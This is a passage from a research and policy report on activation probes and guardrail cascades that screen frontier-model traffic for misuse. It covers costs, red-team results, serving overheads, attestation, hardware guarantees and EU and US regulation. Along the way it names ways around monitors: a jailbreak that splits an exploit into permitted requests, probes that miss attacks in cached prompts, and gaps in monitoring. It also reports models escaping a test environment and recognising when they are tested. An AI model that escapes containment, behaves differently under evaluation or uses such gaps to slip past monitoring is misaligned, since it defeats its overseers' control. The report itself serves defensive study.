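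The final system used about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1 per cent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 classifiers added 23.7 per cent for the model they protected. When the team ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges.

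Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The clearest gain is the saving in compute. The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is much lower than the 0.38 per cent Anthropic reported in 2025, but slightly higher than the rates of the two preceding systems.

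It is also unclear whether the final system is harder to break than the exchange classifier. At the exchange classifier's failure rate, we would expect about 1.75 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none about half the time. The two systems protected different Claude models, which makes them harder to compare. But the team gave the later attackers sample questions and larger rewards, so the final system probably faced a harder test.

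### Letting the probe decide the clear cases

Kramár and colleagues built a different kind of cascade for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to a language model only if the score falls in between.

Suppose that, out of 100 attacks, 60 score above the upper threshold, 35 fall in between and five score below the lower one. If the language model catches 90 per cent of the attacks it receives, the cascade catches 60 + 31.5, or about 92. If both monitors had to agree, the language model would also have to confirm the 60 high-scoring attacks, and the system would catch only 90 per cent of 95, or about 86. The disadvantage is that the cascade flags a harmless prompt with a very high probe score without sending it to the language model.

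With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade missed fewer attacks than Flash alone while using Flash on less than 10 per cent of prompts. The cascade also had a lower combined error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, on a measure that counted flagging an ordinary harmless prompt ten times as much as missing an attack.

Using the language model more often reduced errors only up to a point. Beyond that, errors increased, presumably because Flash's wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse choice than Flash at every level of spending. But the margins of error overlap for most of these settings, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

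### What Anthropic and OpenAI use

Claude Fable 5 has had two-stage screening for hacking since its launch in June 2026, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. In Fable 5.1, if the probe identifies a conversation as related to cybersecurity, it passes the conversation to a language model, whether or not it seems harmful.

It is easier to recognise a request's topic than its purpose. The probes in Schwarz's test caught nearly all harmful requests but also blocked most legitimate requests on the same topics. That would be a serious fault in a monitor that blocks users, but it matters much less in one that only selects conversations for a language model to check. The language model then has to check more conversations, especially on a service that many programmers use.

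To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected conversations that broke its rules on hacking, made variants resembling the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and repeatedly added new attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks the model carries out on its own, because large-scale abuse depends on them.

Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, but found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers did obtain an exploit by splitting the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Gray Swan built an automated attacker that tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones. These tests covered all the safeguards together,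 including the model's own refusals, so we can't tell from them how much the cascade contributed.

The classifiers flagged the hacking tests so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same on them as Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over flagged requests. The newer Fable 5.2 also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though the company may have changed how the screening works.

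OpenAI also uses probes, which it calls activation classifiers. It added them to GPT-5.6 to detect hacking misuse, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). They work alongside the model's refusals, other classifiers and later checks for abuse. OpenAI doesn't explain how it combines these safeguards, so we don't know whether it uses the probes to select which conversations the other classifiers check.

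OpenAI gave the monitors for its next model, Astra, more context on high-risk users, which should help detect a harmful task spread over several conversations. It also added classifiers to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, rather than misuse by its users. They read the model's reasoning and actions and stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorised.

### Do both monitors make the same mistakes?

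Whether a cascade works best when its layers make independent errors depends on its rule for blocking. The table assumes that the probe alone would catch 98 per cent of attacks and the classifier alone 95 per cent. In the last column, the classifier misses every attack that the probe misses, plus some others.

| Rule for blocking | Recall if misses are independent | Recall if misses overlap completely |
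|---|---|---|
| Both monitors must flag the attack | 93.1% | 95% |
| Either monitor can block it | 99.9% | 98% |

If both monitors must agree, independent misses lower recall, because each monitor lets through attacks that the other would have caught. But independence also reduces false alarms under this rule. If the probe flags 2 per cent of harmless conversations and the classifier independently flags 0.5 per cent, both flag only 0.01 per cent. Anthropic's weighted score falls between the two rules, because a strong signal from one monitor can outweigh a weak one from the other, but only after the probe has escalated the exchange.

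Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly different monitors ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The smaller text classifier's ranking was closer to the Haiku classifier's than the probe's was, which helps explain why adding the probe to the Haiku classifier improved the results more than adding the smaller classifier did. The probe and the classifiers probably still miss some of the same attacks, because they were trained on the same conversations and another of Anthropic's classifiers supplied the probe's labels.

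Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment on a small model is evidence against relying on this, since the prompts that fooled the model usually got past its probe too. In Karne's test, probes and guardrail models missed many of the same indirectly worded requests. Their errors still seem different enough to make combining them worthwhile, but multiplying their miss rates would probably underestimate the chance of an attack fooling both.

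### Where to apply a patch

When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer first has to find out which monitor missed it. Suppose the probe escalates only 40 per cent of the jailbreak's variants and the classifier catches 95 per cent of those. The cascade then stops 38 per cent of the variants. A perfect classifier would raise this to only 40 per cent, but retraining the probe to escalate 98 per cent would raise it to 93 per cent.

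The same reasoning applies to the classifier that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5. It blocks the technique that led to the suspension in over 99 per cent of cases (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). If this classifier receives only what a probe escalates, the probe must escalate over 99 per cent of those cases too.

While retraining the probe, the developer can lower its threshold as a temporary patch. Escalating 10 per cent of conversations instead of 2 per cent makes the second stage use five times as much compute, but that is still a tenth of what the classifier would use to read everything. This works only if the new attack scores just below the old threshold. If it scores as low as ordinary conversations, the developer would have to escalate nearly everything until the new probe is ready.

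If the probe already escalates the attack but the classifier clears it, the developer should retrain the classifier. The classifier is also usually the better place to fix overblocking, because a false alarm from the probe alone only uses some extra computing. In a system with two thresholds, like Google's, the developer may also have to raise the threshold above which the probe blocks prompts directly. In a system that adds the two scores, like Anthropic's, retraining either monitor changes the final score, so the developer also has to check the final threshold.

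A failing probe can be hard to notice. If an update to the frontier model lowers the probe's scores, fewer conversations reach the classifier, costs fall and fewer users complain, so the system may appear to have improved. Running the classifier on a random sample of unescalated conversations would help very little. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and the probe misses two of those, a daily sample of 100,000 would include a missed conversation about once every 50 days.

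Rerunning known attacks reveals such a failure much sooner. OpenAI did this with Astra, checking that its safeguards still covered every jailbreak from earlier rounds of testing.

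## What does probing demand of hardware and serving software?

A guardrail model can run on any machine that receives the text. A probe needs internal numbers from the chips running the frontier model, and the software on those chips normally discards them soon after computing them. Keeping them long enough to read requires changes to the software but no new hardware. New hardware becomes important when someone outside the company wants proof that the probe ran.

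### Where the activations are

Frontier models run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Each accelerator has its own fast memory; the H100, a common NVIDIA GPU, has 80 GB. While a model is in use, most of this memory holds its weights and the key-value cache, a store of numbers the model uses for information about the earlier text when it processes each new token.

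*PrefixBench-H100* (2026), a study of how quickly models start to answer, describes two phases of work. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and fills the cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time and reads the whole cache at each step.

The cache doesn't contain the activations that most probes read. The model computes the cached numbers from these activations and passes the activations to the next layer. They aren't used after that, so the serving software, which feeds requests to the model and manages its memory, reuses the space. Keeping the activations would leave less room for the caches of other users' conversations.

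Some internal numbers never reach this memory because, to save time, the software merges several steps of arithmetic into one and writes out only the final result. A monitor that needs a number from the middle of a merged step forces the chip to write it out, which can change the rounding. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small Qwen model in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. Reading the activations between layers left the model's output identical to the last bit, but reading certain numbers inside the attention calculation changed it slightly.

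vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, doesn't give users general access to these internal numbers. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, present a plug-in that does. The developer lists the layers and tokens to capture in a configuration file, which is specific to one model.

How the software captures activations greatly affects how fast it runs. vLLM records the GPU's sequence of operations once and then replays it, so the GPU doesn't have to wait for instructions from the server's main processor. The simplest way to capture activations is to run Python code whenever a layer finishes, but this prevents the replay. Yu and colleagues tested an earlier version of the plug-in that worked this way and copied out every layer's activations. Even at one request per second, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token. The new version captures activations within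 the recorded sequence. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining slowdown as small but give no figure.

### How much data a probe would have to move

One layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 activation numbers per token, or about 16 KB at 16 bits each, so all 80 layers produce about 1.3 MB. The table shows how much data a server would have to export if it processed 10,000 tokens a second across many users.

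| What leaves the accelerator | Per token | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | about 5 bytes | 50 KB | 4 GB |
| A probe's score | 4 bytes | 40 KB | 3.5 GB |
| Activations from one layer | 16 KB | 164 MB | 14 TB |
| Activations from all layers | 1.3 MB | 13 GB | 1,100 TB |

An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB a second with its own memory, but only 128 GB a second with the rest of the server over a link called PCIe (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Part II*). The PCIe figure counts both directions, so about 64 GB a second can leave the chip. Exporting one layer's activations would hardly affect the link, while exporting those of all 80 layers would take up about a fifth of its outward capacity.

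Long prompts are harder because prefill processes tokens much faster than decoding does. At 100,000 tokens a second, the 80 layers would produce 131 GB a second, twice what the link can carry. Yu and colleagues deliberately created such an overload by capturing data at 325 points in a model during prefill, including its bulky attention patterns. This increased running time by 575 to 726 per cent. When they let the software skip some requests, the overhead fell from 692 to 56 per cent. Skipping requests is reasonable for research, but a safety monitor would miss every harmful request it skipped.

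Running the probe on the accelerator avoids the problem, because only the score has to leave. Even a linear probe that reads every layer doesn't need all the activations at once. Its score is a sum with one term per layer:

score = b + w(1)·h(1) + w(2)·h(2) + … + w(80)·h(80)

Here h(1) is the token's activations at the first layer and w(1) is the probe's weights for that layer. The software can compute the first term as soon as the first layer finishes, add the second term when the second layer finishes, and so on. It keeps one running total per token instead of storing 1.3 MB.

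### Measured overheads

Three systems from 2026 show how much overhead capturing or probing activations adds in practice. Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, which copies activations to a reserved area of GPU memory, then moves them to the server's main memory while the model keeps running. When the team removed the reserved area, the overhead of a decoding step rose from 5 to 64 per cent.

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a small neural network that reads three of a language model's layers and scores each token as the model writes, to detect harmful requests, unsafe answers and made-up facts. The company built it into vLLM and another serving program, SGLang, and trained versions for 29 open models.

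In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) tested whether a server could run a thousand probes at once. Their probes are short logical rules, such as "feature A and not feature B". The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often recognise what a feature represents, such as a promotional offer. The average rule uses about four features, and the software computes only the features the rules need.

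| System | What it does | Model tested | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | Exports activations to the server's main memory | Three models with 4 to 14 billion weights | 0.4–6.8% in batch jobs, about 6% in live serving |
| SingProbe | Scores tokens using three layers | Ling-3.0-flash | Under 0.5% more time per token; about 1–2% more before the first token if it also reads the prompt |
| GateWatch | Runs 1,000 probes across 42 layers | Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 2–3% less text per second |

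SingProbe is the closest to what a developer would deploy to stop harmful answers. In Ant Group's tests, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and up to 32 requests at a time, it added less than 0.5% overhead per token. Reading more than three layers barely improved its safety scores. But Anthropic's linear probe did worse when it read fewer layers, so the number of layers a developer needs may depend on the kind of probe.

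Spanioli and David also measured how much the running total saves. Storing the activations of all 42 layers, without running any probes, cut the server's output by 7.2 per cent. They then ran 1,000 ordinary linear probes that averaged activations over the prompt. With stored activations, the server lost 15 per cent of its output and 24 per cent of the space for the key-value cache. When it processed each layer's activations as soon as they were computed, it lost 4 per cent of its output and less than 1 per cent of the cache space. Most of the saving therefore came from how the software handled activations, and both ordinary probes and logical rules can benefit from it.

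These tests used models much smaller than the largest frontier models, and many of GateWatch's thousand probes were synthetic copies made to test speed. A probe should add proportionally less computation as models grow, because doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the model's computation per token but only doubles a linear probe's. Anthropic and Google already run probes on their public models, which is better evidence that large models can support them.

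### Models split across chips

A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it doesn't fit on one 80 GB chip. Developers can split it in several ways, including by layer. If one chip holds layers 1 to 40 and another holds layers 41 to 80, a probe that reads layer 31 runs only on the first chip. If a linear probe reads every layer, the first chip can send the probe's running total to the second along with the activations.

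Developers can also divide the work within each layer among chips. If each of eight chips holds 1,024 of the 8,192 activation numbers, each can multiply its numbers by the matching probe weights, and the software then adds the eight results. A developer who wants the activations themselves has to reassemble the pieces. DMI-Lib labels each piece with the chip it came from so that another program can do this later. Using DMI-Lib added 1.7 to 3.3 per cent to the running time of a 14-billion-weight model on up to four GPUs.

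### Prompts the model has already read

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions or a document that a user asks several questions about. To avoid processing this text again, vLLM can divide prompts into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and reuse the cached results for blocks it has already processed. The model then computes no new activations for those tokens, so a probe has nothing to read there.

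Suppose a user uploads a long file that contains a harmful request, then asks a question about it. A probe that takes the highest score in the conversation would detect the request the first time. If the user asks a second question, the model may reuse its cached computation for the file, and the probe would read only the activations for the new question and the answer. Those activations reflect the file to some extent, but perhaps too weakly for the probe to flag them.

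One solution is to store the probe's scores with the cached blocks, which takes only a few bytes per token. After patching the probe, the developer would have to discard those scores and process the text again, or the old probe's mistakes would remain in the cache. Another solution is to judge the request from the activations of the answer. SingProbe averages its scores for the request over the tokens of the answer, so it can work without reading the prompt, but the model has to start answering before the probe can judge the request.

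None of the overhead figures establishes how well probes work with cached prompts. Spanioli and David, for instance, turned prompt caching off for their main speed tests.

### Rounding and different chips

If a developer quantizes a model's activations as well as its weights, a probe has less data to read, because each activation takes one byte at 8 bits instead of two at 16. However, the software usually stores a scaling factor with the quantized values, and the probe has to apply it to recover their original magnitude. Duan's tests suggest that the loss of precision itself barely affects how well a probe ranks requests.

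Even without quantization, two chips can give slightly different activations for the same text because they may add numbers in a different order and round the results differently. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 2.334 rounds to about 2.328. If a monitor's threshold is 2.33, rounding alone would change whether it flags the text.

Spanioli and David compared GateWatch's verdicts in vLLM with those from a standard version of the same model. Fourteen of 7,014 verdicts (0.2 per cent) differed, probably because of rounding near a threshold. That rate would be high for a monitor that should flag only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. GateWatch is probably more sensitive to rounding than most probes, because it turns each feature into a yes or no before combining the results. But a developer that serves one model on several kinds of chip should still measure the false positive rate on each.

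### Proving that a monitor ran

All the measurements above come from ordinary chips, so a developer that controls its servers can run a probe without new hardware and check that the probe is working. An outsider sees only the prompt and the answer, and usually can't tell from them whether a probe ran.

Attestation can provide evidence by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash, which is a short string derived from the program's code that changes if anyone alters the code. The hardware then signs a statement with a secret key that the machine's operator can't read.

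Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this method to prove that a guardrail had checked an AI agent's answer. Their signed statement contains two hashes:

m = hash(the guardrail program), d = hash(the prompt and the answer)

The user checks that the signature is genuine, that m matches the published program, and that d matches the conversation. These checks detected all 210 simulated attempts to change the guardrail's code, the statement or the answer. The developer can keep its agent secret because only the guardrail program has to be public.

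The system took about 34 per cent longer to respond than one without the protected environment. It also needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much, though still only 19 cents an hour.

Even with the proof, a user has to trust the company that ran Llama Guard 3, because the protected program sent the text to the model over the internet. Llama Guard 3 also caught only 54 per cent of unsafe texts in the test, and a dishonest developer could look for answers that get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting the proof as evidence that an agent is safe.

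Attesting a probe is harder than attesting a guardrail model, which can run in its own protected environment and receive the text from outside. A probe's protected environment has to include the accelerators running the frontier model, or the operator could feed the probe with activations from a harmless conversation. The signed statement would have to cover the frontier model's weights, the serving software, the probe and its threshold. The developer wouldn't have to publish all of these, since an auditor could inspect them once and publish their hashes.

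Google and Amazon already rent out protected environments, but their main services for running AI models don't offer them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, rates attested use of a model as feasible in the near term and estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement for attestation within two to three years.

### A guarantee processor on the data path

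Attestation can show which program produced an answer, but it can't stop the operator from running another copy of the model without the probe. Petrie and Aarne propose a stronger system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds a small guarantee processor to each accelerator or group of accelerators and encloses both in a case that reveals tampering or disables the chip if someone opens it. In one version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through an interlock that the guarantee processor controls. If the accelerator breaks a rule, the interlock can block its output.

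Petrie and Aarne work through the example of counting the operations used to train a model. They don't design a system for checking probes, but the same parts could in principle hold back each answer until a particular probe has cleared it.

The main difficulty is that an interlock at the edge of the accelerator can read only prompts, answers and the data accelerators send each other. If the model is split after layer 40, that layer's activations pass through the interlock, and the guarantee processor could run a probe on them itself. But layer 31's activations would stay inside the chip. An interlock between the chip and its memory could read far more, but it would have to handle about 3,000 GB a second.

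The guarantee processor could instead read the accelerator's memory directly, which NVIDIA's chips allow other devices to do. The serving software would have to leave the activations in an agreed place, and the processor would need a way to check that they were genuine. Petrie and Aarne suggest recomputing random samples of the accelerator's work. Suppose an operator skips the probe in 1 per cent of a million daily conversations, and the processor rechecks one conversation in 1,000. It would recheck about ten of the 10,000 skipped conversations a day, with about a one in 22,000 chance of rechecking none of them. The check would have to tolerate small rounding differences without giving the operator room to cheat.

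The table compares what an outsider could learn from each method, assuming that it works as intended.

| Question | Attestation | Interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Did a particular probe run on this conversation? | Yes, if the protected environment includes the accelerators | Yes, if the guarantee processor can read or recompute the activations |
| Did the system block the answer when the probe raised an alarm? | Yes, if the attested program controls the output | Yes, and the interlock can block the answer itself |
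| Does the operator run other copies of the model without the probe? | No | It can prevent this only on chips that have an interlock |
| Does the probe catch dangerous requests? | No | No |

Only testing can answer the last question, but attestation would make the tests more useful because an outsider could confirm that the probe in service is the one the testers examined.

The interlock is much less mature than attestation. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described it as a design, and the one flexHEG prototype they mention measured only power use. They estimated that building the parts into new accelerators would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If a manufacturer had started that month, both steps would be complete between about 2029 and 2033. Replacing the network cards in existing servers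 could be faster, but large cloud companies have their own network hardware and would find it costly to change.

Physical attacks are a problem for both methods. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA did not claim its protected environment could withstand sophisticated tampering, and they think governments could probably break into even the best available secure cases.

Both methods also complicate patching. Retraining a probe changes its hash, so outsiders have to accept the new version before they can rely on its attestations. With flexHEG, the guarantee processor could require signatures from several parties before installing an update. That would stop a developer from quietly weakening the probe, but it could delay an urgent patch. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for changes within agreed limits. New probe weights might qualify, but someone would still have to test each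 patch before approving it, because the wrong weights would keep a probe from ever raising an alarm.

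## Who can run or inspect a probe, and what follows for policy?

Anyone who can send text to a model and read its answers can put a guardrail model around it, but only someone who controls the software that serves the model can run a probe. Outsiders who want to check a company's probe need white-box access, or they have to trust what the company reports.

### What each party can do

The developer of a closed model, whose weights it keeps to itself, can run and change both kinds of monitor, usually without telling anyone.

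Suppose a hospital rents a model from a developer to answer patients' questions. The hospital can add its own guardrail model, test it on a thousand past questions and replace it if it blocks too many. But it can't add a probe, because the developer sends it only text, not the model's internal computations. If the developer promises that its own probe is running, the hospital can't check this without attestation, which the main AI services don't yet offer.

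A cloud company can add a probe if it runs the serving software, as it does when it offers an open-weight model as a service. If it only rents machines to a developer, the developer controls the software. A protected environment could prove to a regulator that the developer's probe ran, but it would also shut the cloud company out even more firmly, because it keeps the machine's owner from seeing what happens inside and therefore from running its own probe.

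Outside evaluators usually have little more access than customers. According to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), they are most often limited to black-box testing, in which they see only inputs and outputs. Developers are reluctant to allow more because outside access is in tension with keeping a system secure (*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, 2025).

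Black-box tests can show whether a whole system stops an attack, but not why. If an evaluator makes 3,000 independent attempts and the system blocks them all, we can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar attempts would succeed. But the probe may have scored many of those attempts only just above its threshold, in which case a small change to the attack or the model could let them through. Evaluators would notice this if they could read the scores. If they could also switch off each layer in turn, as Anthropic did in its 2025 tests, they would learn how much the system depends on the probe.

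Without a legal right to such access, governments have to ask for it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, recounts that Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

| Party | Can it add or test a text guardrail? | Can it run a probe? | Can it inspect the developer's probe? |
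|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer renting the model | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud company | Yes, if it can read the text | Only if it runs the serving software | Only with the developer's agreement |
| Outside evaluator | Yes | Only with white-box access | Only with white-box access |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, if it orders the necessary access | Yes, if it orders the necessary access |
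| User of a downloaded open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer published one |

### What European law requires

The European Commission has unusually broad powers to access AI models. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if it can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer has complied with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through an ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

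The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the access to cover the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. This access can match that of the developer's own employees. The regulation doesn't mention probes, but inspecting the state of a running model would include reading its activations. The Commission could therefore examine a developer's probe or try one of its own, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work under a duty of confidentiality.

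In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. US officials used export controls to similar effect in the dispute over Fable 5.

These powers let the Commission look inside a system, but they don't settle which monitor a developer should use. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to giving guidance. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show compliance with the Act. Signatories promise safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and attempts to fine-tune them away. The code's examples include monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, filtering training data, training a model to refuse and limiting who can use it. It doesn't mention probes as a safeguard, although its last example, "other emerging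 safety mitigations", could include them. A developer can therefore choose a guardrail model, a probe, both or neither, as long as its safeguards are robust enough.

Under the code's appendix on testing, teams that evaluate a model should have adequate access to it, including its activations where appropriate, with security measures to match. The appendix also covers independent external evaluators and requires tests of how well the safeguards hold up under attack.

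The list is shorter for testing after release: outside evaluators should get free access to the model as sold, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. That last version helps them measure what the model could do without a monitor, but not how well the monitor works.

The code might still push developers towards probes. Under it, they will often be expected to adopt at least the state of the art, so if most frontier developers adopt probes, the AI Office could argue that a developer without one falls short. The developer could cite another passage, which says alternative methods are welcome if they are at least as safe. Signatories must also review their safety framework if they have good reason to think their safeguards have become much less effective. A model update that badly damaged a probe could trigger such a review.

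Martino Lena criticises the code for leaving developers to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the judgement calls developers have to make, and that each developer explain its choices. Setting a probe's threshold is one such choice, and an inspector could find the threshold in the software but not the reason for it.

### What US states require

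Three US states mainly regulate what large developers publish and report. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the statutes quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
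|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use of AI |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year |

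None of these duties specifies a kind of monitor. The Illinois audit comes closest to an inspection. If a developer promised in its framework to run a probe on all traffic, an auditor could presumably ask for evidence that it ran, but if the developer promised only suitable safeguards, the auditor might never ask about the probe. The law also requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess whether their safeguards work, but describing black-box tests could meet that duty.

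### A standard based on results

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their leaderboard in July 2026, also does not prescribe a method. It requires that no known or easily discovered version of a set of common jailbreaks can reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass casualties or cyberattacks. Like the leaderboard, version 1.0 does not cover attacks that adapt to the model's responses. FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum, so a model that meets it may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks protections that other developers already use.

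Activation monitors are one of five recommendations for meeting the standard, but they are not required. The others are to monitor the model's written reasoning, filter inputs and outputs, train the model to prioritize its developer's instructions over its users', and test combinations of jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues think activation monitors can often be harder to bypass than text filters.

A regulator could already adopt a standard like this, since FAR.AI ran all its tests through ordinary interfaces. But the results depend on how well the testers recognise a successful attack. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the automatic graders missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76 per cent, barely above the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. One that worked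 90 per cent of the time would score about 69 per cent and not count. The graders may well miss fewer of the clearest successes, which would make the undercount smaller. Even so, a regulator should treat a pass as weaker evidence than a failure.

### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. They focus on how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, rather than on the classifiers that guard public models. But the same access would let an evaluator inspect a probe, and the first two assessments show how much an outsider can learn about monitors this way.

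In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitors. The staff member found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, including some agent activity going entirely unmonitored. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

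The second assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, and the analysis cost about $400,000 in computing. They couldn't query the model involved, and they estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

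OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal traffic goes unmonitored, but its monitors did not run on the tests in which the incident occurred. Even a probe with perfect recall would have missed the incident if OpenAI had not run it on those tests, so an inspector has to check where a monitor runs as well as how accurate it is.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, because monitoring systems change too quickly for occasional visits. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings it merely disliked. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or a similar body, and eventually to a government.

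*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a scale that runs from time-limited audits to continuous checks that would hold up against deception, and the first two assessments were near the lower end. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators, and Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum is more reserved and says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

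### Should the law require internal monitoring?

A law could require developers to run a probe or to let someone inspect the monitors they have. These two requirements raise different objections.

One reason to require a probe is that a cascade like Anthropic's costs very little, so developers that control their own serving software could hardly call it too expensive. A shared requirement would also help because attackers can move to whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

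The case for inspection is that it gives stronger evidence. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, points out that recent models have shown signs of recognising when they are being tested. A model that behaves better during a test can make its safeguards look better too, and an evaluator who sees only its answers may not notice. White-box access gives the evaluator more ways to detect this, but probes have a mixed record, so reading activations won't always reveal it.

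Developers' main objection to inspection is the risk to their weights and trade secrets. Someone who stole a remote evaluator's login might be able to copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work reduces this danger, because evaluators can use company computers in secure rooms while the developer logs what they do. They also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must already wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

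The written findings are harder to protect. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A report on which attacks a probe misses would help attackers if it became public through a similar order. Redaction and protective orders can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

Inspection can also harm users' privacy. Running a probe doesn't have to, since it can read the activations, return a score and discard everything else. But an evaluator who wants to know how often it wrongly flags real users has to look at real conversations, or at stored activations, which contain much of the same information. Synthetic conversations would protect users better but give a less reliable estimate of the false positive rate. Testing a guardrail model involves the same tradeoff.

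A different weakness of requiring a probe is that a bad one would satisfy the requirement, even one that had mainly learned the style of its training data. A regulator could add a minimum recall, but that standard could apply to any monitoring method, so there would be little reason to insist on a probe. Naming one technique in law could also discourage developers from replacing it with something better.

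The duty could favour large companies as well. A start-up that builds its product on a rented closed model can't run a probe, so if the duty applied to everyone who sells an AI product, the start-up would depend on its supplier to comply. Applying the duty only to whoever runs the serving software would solve most of this problem. Requiring proof from the hardware would bring it back, because companies that own their data centres could install the equipment needed while others waited for their cloud provider.

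The case for inspection seems stronger than the case for requiring probes. Inspection is useful whichever monitor a developer chooses, and most of the objections to it concern how evaluators handle sensitive information, which bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have long had to manage. The EU's rules already come close to this position, since they require robust safeguards without prescribing a method and give the Commission the power to inspect models.

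### Models that anyone can download

None of these duties lets a developer control what someone does with a downloaded open-weight model. The user has all the access that evaluators of closed models lack, and can run, study or improve a probe, or leave out both the probe and any guardrail model. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines might welcome Ant Group's ready-made probes, but a criminal would not install them.

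Rules for companies that host open-weight models would still help somewhat. The largest of these models need several expensive accelerators, so many people use them through a host, which can run either kind of monitor. But well-funded attackers could buy or rent accelerators and run the models themselves.

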